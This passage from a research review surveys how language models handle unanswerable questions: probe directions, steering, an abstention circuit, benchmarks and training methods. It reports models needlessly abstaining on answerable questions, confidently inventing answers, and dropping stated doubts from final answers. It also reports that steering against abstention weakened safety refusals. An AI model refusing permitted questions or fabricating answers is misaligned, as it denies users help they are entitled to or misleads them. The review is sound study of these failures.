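With SQuAD's threshold, the score classified nearly every MuSiQue question as unanswerable. After resetting the threshold, the same score separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. The reset barely improved the Natural Questions direction's performance on MuSiQue, but across all transfers it brought performance to within 2.6% of that of directions derived from the test dataset.

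In the prompt experiments, the option prompt made Llama abstain on nearly half of the answerable MuSiQue questions but on few of SQuAD's. This may be because the model applies something like a single abstention threshold to every dataset, so a prompt that sets the threshold well for SQuAD 2.0 sets it badly for MuSiQue. This is a guess, but it fits the direction of the error.

### What strong steering does

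To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Lavi and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations, a technique called steering:

new *h* = *h* + α*v̂*

A positive α pushes the model towards abstaining, and a negative α pushes it towards answering. The table gives abstention rates, averaged over datasets, at the two extremes of α.

| Steering strength | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
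|---|---|---|
| α = −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| α = +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

When steered at +2, the model abstained on almost every question. On an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, its choice between answering and abstaining would be right 50.8% of the time, or about chance. Steering had therefore not made the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

This is expected because *v̂* has length 1, so adding α*v̂* raises every question's score by exactly α. The order of the questions stays the same, and the effect on the classification is the same as lowering the threshold by α. Step 2 of the method also selected the direction for how well it produced the reply "unanswerable", regardless of whether it limited that reply to questions that were actually unanswerable. So steering seems to change the model's willingness to answer.

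Steering might instead work by supplying false evidence that the passage lacks the answer. Adding the same amount of evidence to every question produces the same replies as lowering the threshold for abstention, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, the 96.8% is not evidence of success at detecting unanswerable questions.

### Impossible questions in maths and code

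Some questions have no answer, regardless of the accompanying text. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied questions that break a formal rule, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, or one about a line of Python code that can only raise an error. Models often gave an ordinary-looking answer, such as 0 for the cotangent. Du and Hu paired each such question with an answerable one about the same operation and kept the two groups equal in length.

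One study used 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. It first removed from the activations the main ways in which answerable questions differ from one another, such as topic and phrasing, and then took the difference between the average activations for answerable and impossible questions. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question with a mean AUROC of 0.939, and with at least 0.841 for every combination of model and dataset. So these models had usable information about impossibility before they began to answer.

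Du and Hu then compared the impossibility direction with the one behind refusals of harmful requests, which they computed from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. They used the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean cosine was 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. The impossibility direction had a higher cosine, 0.40, with a direction that separated impossible questions the model had flagged from those it had answered anyway, though that comparison covered fewer models.

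Their explanation is that the models represent the fact that a question can't be answered but don't reliably use it when replying. Refusal training seems to have taught them to refuse based on a different signal. The two directions were already nearly perpendicular in base models, so instruction tuning apparently didn't cause the separation.

The value of 0.087 depends on the clean-up step. Without that step, the mean cosine was 0.240 and the highest was 0.781, mostly because both directions also reflected topic and phrasing.

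Mistral-7B was the only model in which steering had clear effects in both directions and both subjects. The share of replies that changed was 33 to 44 percentage points higher than when steering along a random direction. In the other three models, steering worked in some cases and failed in others. For Qwen3-14B on maths, it failed in both directions.

Passage questions were only a side test, and the results were weak. On pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions about the same paragraph, adding the direction increased abstention by 4 to 24 points compared with adding a random one. The effect of subtracting it could not be evaluated because the four models abstained on only zero to four unanswerable questions without intervention. The 0.939 is therefore good evidence about broken rules in maths and code, but weak evidence about whether a model recognises that a paragraph lacks a date.

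### A proposed circuit for committing or abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues searched their ten models for the parts that might keep information about answerability from determining the reply. They used the difference between the first-word scores for answering and abstaining, which they call the commit-abstain margin. On average, the margin favoured an answer for 27% of unanswerable questions.

The margin is nearly a sum of contributions from the model's components, which are attention heads (they move information between words) and feed-forward blocks (they transform it at each word). Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the most promising components a setting from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and tuned the settings together to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to move every setting toward 1, and separately toward 0, and kept the components that resisted.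 A median of 5.2% of components remained, which the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit.

Components that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. In a typical failure, the push towards an answer builds up through most of the network, and a late correction is too weak to reverse it.

Boosting the components up to threefold changed the errors as follows.

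| Components boosted | Wrongly abstained | Wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |

Boosting the abstaining components again changed only the model's willingness to answer. It replaced one kind of error with the other, and accuracy on an even split would have gone from 69.2% to 69.4%. A small classifier trained on the components' separate contributions was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The model evidently loses some information about answerability when it adds the contributions together.

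The circuit is a set of components selected statistically, and their labels need careful reading. According to the paper's appendix, a component can count as "abstaining" even if it pushes towards an answer on every question, as long as it pushes harder on unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe the circuit as a group-level account. They didn't compare prompts, so their study doesn't show whether an option prompt weakens the early push or strengthens the late correction.

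### Abstaining and refusing

A model may say "I can't answer that" because the passage lacks the answer or because the request is dangerous. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, compared these two cases in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed one direction from SQuAD 2.0, one from unsolvable maths problems and one from questions with false premises, then extracted the component that the three directions had most in common.

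Steering along this shared abstention direction produced a different kind of reply from steering along the refusal direction. When Llama 3.1 was asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, abstention steering made it reply that there was no record of such a person, while refusal steering made it reply that it couldn't provide information. The answer is Cleopatra, so abstention steering also introduced a falsehood. It made the models abstain on 88–93% of the answerable trivia questions they had previously answered, so strong steering again mainly produced over-abstention.

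The two directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.68, far above Du and Hu's 0.087. Part of the gap probably comes from Du and Hu's clean-up step, and the studies also used different questions and models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety share a dominant direction, with differences appearing sharply in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which also covers ambiguous questions, found partial sharing. The claim that the two are unrelated is therefore too strong in general. Recognising an impossible question seems to be separate from safety refusal, but declining to answer may rely on some of the same mechanisms. Lim and colleagues found that steering a model away from abstaining also weakened its safety refusals, so anyone who edits activations to reduce over-abstention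 should check for that side effect.

### Unused information and shortcuts

One well-known weakness of inferring recognition from probes is that a probe may read information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. The erasure, steering and circuit experiments partly address this, because changing the signal changed the replies. But strong steering can push activations far outside their normal range and break the model, so an effect at extreme strength is poor evidence that ordinary variation in the signal affects the replies. On SQuAD 2.0 questions, Du and Hu measured an apparent effect of 34 points for Mistral-7B at the highest steering strength, which shrank to 4 points once they excluded garbled output.

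The other weakness is that a probe may learn a shortcut, such as the length of the question. In RepLiQA, the lengths of the question and the document were together enough to predict most of the labels. Slobodkin and colleagues compared their probes with first-layer probes, which scored between 15 and 48. This is a weak control because the first layer represents a single word without its context, so it can't reveal the question's length or phrasing. A last-layer probe could score higher by using only those features.

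Transfer between datasets is better evidence, since a shortcut that works in one dataset will often fail in another. The large drop in the ordinary probe's recall suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to its own dataset, while Lavi and colleagues' direction transferred much better. But the same researchers built the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions and MuSiQue by the same method, so the same shortcut may work in both. On questions further from the training material, the direction's F1 after resetting the threshold was 71–79 for SelfAware but only 59–62 for CREPE, a set of forum questions with false premises.

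Du and Hu did the most to rule out shortcuts. On school maths problems matched so that length had no predictive value, their method still reached an AUROC of 0.799. It also separated impossible from possible questions (0.96) much better than hard from easy ones (0.61). These controls apply to maths, whereas the comparisons of answerability prompts used passages.

For passage questions, the most useful experiment still to be done is to repeat the 2023 comparison on a current model. Researchers could run the same questions under both prompts, train the probe under one and test it under the other, and compare the AUROC on a dataset the probe was not trained on. A clear rise in AUROC, like the increase in F1 for OPT-IML on MuSiQue, would mean that the prompt had improved the model's recognition of unanswerable questions as well as changing its replies.

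## How much hallucination remains in recent models

Recent models still answer some unanswerable questions even when the prompt gives them a way to abstain. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) measured how often this happens on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, 5,010 of them labeled "unanswerable". They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models. Each model had to return either an answer or empty square brackets, which counted as an abstention.

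The researchers chose the prompt in a pilot study of six candidates, three written by people and three written or revised by software. The chosen prompt, which they gave to all five models, came from GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on its results. The researchers never ran a model without the option to abstain, so the study measures how much hallucination remains when a good prompt offers that option, but not how much the prompt reduced hallucination.

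The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) the three open models on 87,000 other SQuAD 2.0 questions. The over-abstention figures for these versions are upper limits, because the paper doesn't separate needless abstentions from answers that didn't match the reference.

| Model | Answered, of those labelled unanswerable | Over-abstention | Exact match, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 3.3% | 85.2% |
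| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 3.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 2.4% | 71.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 2.2% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 2.1% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 5.4% | at most 6.1% | 94.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 6.0% | at most 19.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 11.9% | at most 6.2% | 90.9% |

The five models without fine-tuning needlessly abstained at similar rates. Claude did so on 165 of the 4,990 answerable questions and Gemini on 171. A model therefore can't have gained its lead just by abstaining more on everything. Sensitivity, calculated with the signal-detection formula from the previous section, rises from about 2.0 for Llama 3 8B to 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 3.0 for Gemini and 3.2 for Claude, so the stronger models are better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

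Optimising the prompt doesn't seem to have helped the weakest model much. Llama 3 8B abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions here, compared with 57% in the experiments by Lavi and colleagues, who used a simple handwritten prompt. The samples and scoring differ, so the handwritten prompt isn't necessarily better.

When few questions are unanswerable, needless abstention may be the more common error. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, Claude would answer about 4 of those 50 and needlessly abstain on about 31 of the 950 answerable ones. Llama 3 8B would answer about 26 and needlessly abstain on about 20. A stricter prompt could help Llama, but Claude already answers so few of the unanswerable questions that it would gain little.

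Fine-tuning cut hallucination sharply without making the Llama models abstain too often. For each model, needless abstentions and non-matching answers together fell from more than 1,400 to just over 300. But the training and test questions both came from SQuAD, so some of the improvement may come from learning its annotators' habits, which wouldn't help with other documents.

### Hallucinations or wrong labels

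Most of the remaining hallucinations may be correct answers to questions wrongly labelled unanswerable. Sekharan and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna judge the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to questions labelled unanswerable. The judge saw the passage, the question and the answer, but not the label. It first decided whether the passage answered the question, then scored the answer from 0 to 1 for support and completeness. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.95 as acceptance.

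The judge accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers (90%) and 517 of Gemini's 564 (92%). If the judge was right, 41 of Claude's answers and 47 of Gemini's were faulty, each less than 1% of the questions labelled unanswerable. Some of those answers may have been incomplete rather than unsupported.

Claude's accepted answers amount to 7.7% of the questions labelled unanswerable, and Gemini's to 10.3%. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 such questions by hand and found 7 answerable, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Label errors could therefore account for nearly all the accepted answers, if the models answered most of the mislabelled questions.

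However, the only judge was another language model, and no person checked its decisions. SQuAD's annotators wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable, so a question that misled Claude could easily mislead the judge too. The judge could also accept an answer that the passage "clearly implied", which may be looser than the annotators' standard. Jain and Garimella's results on SQuAD 2.0 depended heavily on which standard was used. Sekharan and colleagues use the scores to find cases worth examining and don't claim to have measured label errors. People could read the 902 accepted answers in a few days, which would largely settle whether the judge was right to accept them.

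The recount is also incomplete, because it still counts every abstention on a question labelled unanswerable as correct. Claude answered only 426 of these questions, so it must have abstained on at least 91 of the 517 for which the judge accepted Gemini's answer. If Gemini's answers to those 91 are sound, Claude's needless abstentions rise from 165 to at least 256. Correcting the labels would therefore make Claude look less prone to hallucination but more prone to abstain needlessly.

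Newer benchmarks still contain doubtful items. *RefusalBench* (2025) starts with questions that all the frontier models in its evaluation could answer, then alters the passages so that a model should sometimes refuse. The human pass rate for its items was 93.1% in one part of the benchmark and 88.3% in the other. An error rate of 5% or 10% on such a test is hard to interpret until someone has checked the errors by hand.

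### Twenty datasets and a long system prompt

SQuAD 2.0 covers only one kind of unanswerable question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. The questions have unknown answers, false premises, outdated or subjective answers, unclear intent, or a context that lacks a necessary detail. The last group, which includes SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, is closest to what this report means by unanswerable.

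The researchers left out the Natural Questions set made by Slobodkin and colleagues because they found that models could answer many of its queries without the passage. This is another reason to be careful with results on that dataset.

The standard prompts did not always mention abstaining. In a published SQuAD 2.0 example, the prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context and gives no option to abstain. The table shows abstention recall averaged over all the datasets, and accuracy on questions with a reference answer.

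| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 77% |
| o1 | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 70B) | 46% | 81% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

Llama 3.1 had almost the same recall with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion, but on the SAGE-QA questions the larger Llama model did much better than the smaller one. The SAGE-QA models came from different Llama versions and had an option prompt, but the kind of question may explain more of the difference. A larger model probably reads a paragraph more accurately, but noticing that a question is subjective or vague may depend more on a model's training than on its size.

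These percentages are also less precise than they look. Llama 3.1 8B judged which replies were abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included the reference label for each question, with a warning that the label might be wrong. If the judge relied on that label, it would overstate every model's performance. The definition of abstention is also broad and includes an answer with a suitable caveat or a correction of a false premise.

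Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. It tells the model "don't provide a guess and respond 'I don't know'" if there isn't enough evidence for a definite answer. It also tells the model to ask for clarification if a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption, and to choose among listed options only when the question contains enough information.

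Recall improved for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant fall in abstention precision. The paper charts these results but doesn't give the numbers in its text. The prompt also contains a knowledge cutoff date and instructions about stereotypes and personal opinions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the sentence about unanswerable questions.

Needless abstention can increase even when precision stays the same. Suppose half of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a prompt raises correct abstentions from 30 to 45 and needless ones from 2 to 3. Precision stays at 93.75%, but needless abstentions rise by half.

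### Reasoning training

The two models at the bottom of the table are reasoning models, and each has a non-reasoning counterpart that started from the same base model. Recall was 20 points lower for DeepSeek R1 Distill than for Llama 3.3 70B, and 28 points lower for s1.1 than for Qwen2.5 32B, although both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions.

The errors resemble those that Saadat and colleagues found in maths problems, where models filled in missing information. One test item had lost its context, leaving only "How many bolts in total does it take?" In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that it needed more context, then treated the question as one about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. More generally, the reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

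Letting s1.1 reason for longer increased its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were less clear. On graduate-level science questions with the context removed, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On school maths problems, its recall was 95% or 96% at every setting.

Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to those two models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The ordinary versions handled unanswerable questions better than the reasoning models did, relative to how each handled answerable ones, and the paper attributes the difference to reasoning training. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that giving credit only for correct answers encourages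 guessing.

Models can also hallucinate often when they are given an explicit option to abstain. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical questions for which the correct answer was unavailable, and included "insufficient information" among the choices. GPT-4o abstained most often, but in only 38% of cases, and GPT-5 had the highest hallucination rate, at 81%. Claude's 8.5% on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore a poor predictor of how often current models will invent answers in other fields.

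### One prompt and one training example

A prompt can restore much of the abstention that models lose through reasoning training. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) measured this on three Qwen3 reasoning models with 744 test items, about 340 of them answerable. The items include school maths problems with missing information and three AbstentionBench datasets on maths, history and graduate-level science. The option prompt tells the model to answer if the given information allows it, and adds, "If it is unanswerable from the given information, abstain."

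The researchers compared this prompt with self-distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had been given the prompt.

1. The model answers a question without the prompt, 32 times.
2. A frozen copy of the model reads each reply with the prompt in front and computes the probability of every possible next word at each point.
3. The training adjusts the first model so that its own next-word probabilities move closer to the copy's.

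The method doesn't need correct answers or answerability labels. One version used 1,120 questions, and another used a single question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call, with the initial rate left out, for ten rounds. Each table cell gives abstention recall, accuracy on answerable questions and over-abstention, in that order, as percentages.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
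|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt, no training | 53.5 / 84.7 / 0.3 | 47.0 / 90.6 / 0.0 | 47.8 / 92.1 / 0.0 |
| Option prompt | 69.6 / 82.6 / 0.6 | 74.8 / 90.3 / 0.6 | 78.7 / 90.0 / 0.0 |
| Training on 1,120 questions | 67.1 / 85.3 / 0.3 | 76.7 / 90.0 / 0.9 | 79.0 / 91.5 / 0.3 |
| Training on one question | 64.1 / 83.8 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 87.1 / 3.2 | 85.9 / 89.1 / 2.6 |

The prompt raised recall by 16 to 31 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by at most about 2 points. By the break-even formula, it does more good than harm for the 4-billion-parameter model if just over 1% of questions are unanswerable, and for the 8-billion-parameter model if more than about 6% are. Even with the prompt, the models handled between a fifth and a third of the unanswerable items wrongly. Not all of these failures are hallucinations, because a model also failed an item if it didn't finish its reasoning.

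Training on the payphone question did better than the prompt for the two larger models, but it also led to more needless abstention. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training gives higher overall accuracy than the prompt only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about 11%.

Much of this extra gain may again come from a change in the threshold for abstaining. For the 4-billion-parameter model, sensitivity was about 3.2 with the prompt and 2.9 after the single-question training, while recall rose by 11 points. The 3.2 figure is unreliable because it depends on just two needless abstentions, but the comparison provides no evidence that training on one question made the model better at recognising missing information.

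The training still depended on the rate being missing. When the researchers put it back into the payphone question and repeated the procedure, abstention recall ended at 45.8%, slightly below its starting value. On an answerable question, the prompted and unprompted models already behave almost alike, so the training has little to transfer.

### Training to abstain and withholding uncertain answers

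Comparisons between training a model to abstain and simpler remedies are often unfair because the methods answer different numbers of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, avoided this by making every method answer the same share of questions. They compared training with using a separate confidence score to withhold the least certain answers until the shares matched.

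At a given share of questions answered, a method can reduce errors in only two ways:

wrong answers left = wrong answers before − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A method corrects a net 5 answers and withholds 30, of which 24 would have been wrong. That leaves 40 − 5 − 24 = 11 wrong answers among 70, or 15.7%. Of the 29 errors removed, 24 depend on knowing when to abstain and 5 come from answering better.

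The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions without passages. TruthRL, a form of reinforcement learning, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, the untrained model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the TruthRL-trained model abstained. When the best confidence score was used to withhold the untrained model's answers instead, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL was therefore no better at deciding when to abstain, and its advantage came from better answers.

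This suggested the simpler approach of training the model only to answer correctly and then using a confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. The table shows the average share of answered questions that the model got wrong. In the last two columns, the confidence score comes from a probe. The share of questions answered is the same across each row.

| Compared with | Trained to abstain | Untrained, with confidence score | Trained for accuracy, with confidence score |
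|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, and UCPO is a form of reinforcement learning that varies the reward for abstaining. Both did worse than just withholding the untrained model's uncertain answers. TruthRL did better than this baseline, but on average no better than combining accuracy training with a confidence score.

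A separate score also lets an operator change how cautious the system is. Training TruthRL with three different rewards for abstention changed its answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, and lowering the reward didn't always make it answer more questions.

For questions about a passage, the score should probably depend on the passage as well as on how likely the answer is to be correct. Joren and colleagues' selective generation does this by combining the model's confidence with a judgment of whether the passage is sufficient. None of the studies cited here compares this method with TruthRL on the same passages.

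Attempts to improve the training reward have so far had mixed results. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention more on questions where most of the model's other attempts were wrong, and less where most were right. This beat fixed rewards on only 17 of 31 AbstentionBench subsets in a single training run, which is weak evidence of an improvement. However, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a higher abstention F1 on questions with unknown answers than three commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Small, specially trained models could therefore still outperform larger models from late 2025 on this task.

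Training can also reduce accuracy if too many of the examples are abstentions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), randomly replacing 30% of the training answers with abstentions significantly reduced accuracy in small models. A prompt can cause over-abstention too, but an operator can quickly remove the prompt.

Training can teach a model to explain what an unanswerable question is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives a model 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. It deducts a point for abstaining on an answerable question. A user who learns that a document lacks a date, and not just that the question is unanswerable, can look for the date elsewhere.

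### Reconstructing the question

Some methods check an answer after the model has written it, without further training. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, start from the idea that a model often hallucinates because it has answered a different question from the one asked. They show the model its reasoning without the original question and ask it to guess the question. If the guess differs too much from the original, the system abstains.

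This should suit cases such as the bolts, where the reasoning would lead back to a question about the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested the method on nine datasets with four models. They counted a decision as right if the system withheld a wrong answer or kept a correct one. Average accuracy ranged from 70% to 76%, compared with 52% to 65% for the best competing method.

On QuAIL, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions are unanswerable, the method was right 61% to 72% of the time. But the competing methods did strangely badly. Prompting two of the models to reflect on their answers gave 30.5% accuracy, whereas deciding whether to abstain by coin toss would give about 50%. Reversing every decision would have given 69.5%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reconstructing the question beats a well-designed answerability prompt, which the researchers did not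 test in the form discussed here.

### Errors that an answerability prompt can't catch

A model can correctly judge that a question is answerable and still answer it wrongly. In the SAGE-QA results, exact match overstates how often this happens. On answerable questions, 888 of Claude's answers and 599 of Gemini's did not match the reference, but the judge accepted about 95% of them as supported and complete. For example, one SQuAD question asks for an instance of the travelling salesman problem. The reference answer is a "round trip through all sites in Milan", so a reply that describes the same trip in other words scores zero.

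After this correction, the judge had marked down 42 of Claude's answers and 36 of Gemini's on answerable questions, compared with 41 and 47 on questions labelled unanswerable. If the judge is roughly right, a prompt that made both models abstain perfectly would remove only about half of their remaining faulty answers.

False passages are a different problem. If a company's handbook lists an outdated price, the question can still be answered from it, but the answer will be wrong, as with the misprinted Norman date in the first section. Asking the model several times won't necessarily reveal the error, because a model that reads the same wrong price each time would give consistent answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can also repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently, so agreement between its answers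 is weaker evidence than agreement with a reliable outside source.

Long replies are difficult because a passage may support only some of their claims. If a summary makes ten claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is only about 82%. The question is still answerable, though, and abstaining would discard a mostly correct summary. The same survey recommends scoring such replies claim by claim and measuring how much correct information remains. A system can check each claim against the passage and remove those that fail, but only after the model has written the reply.
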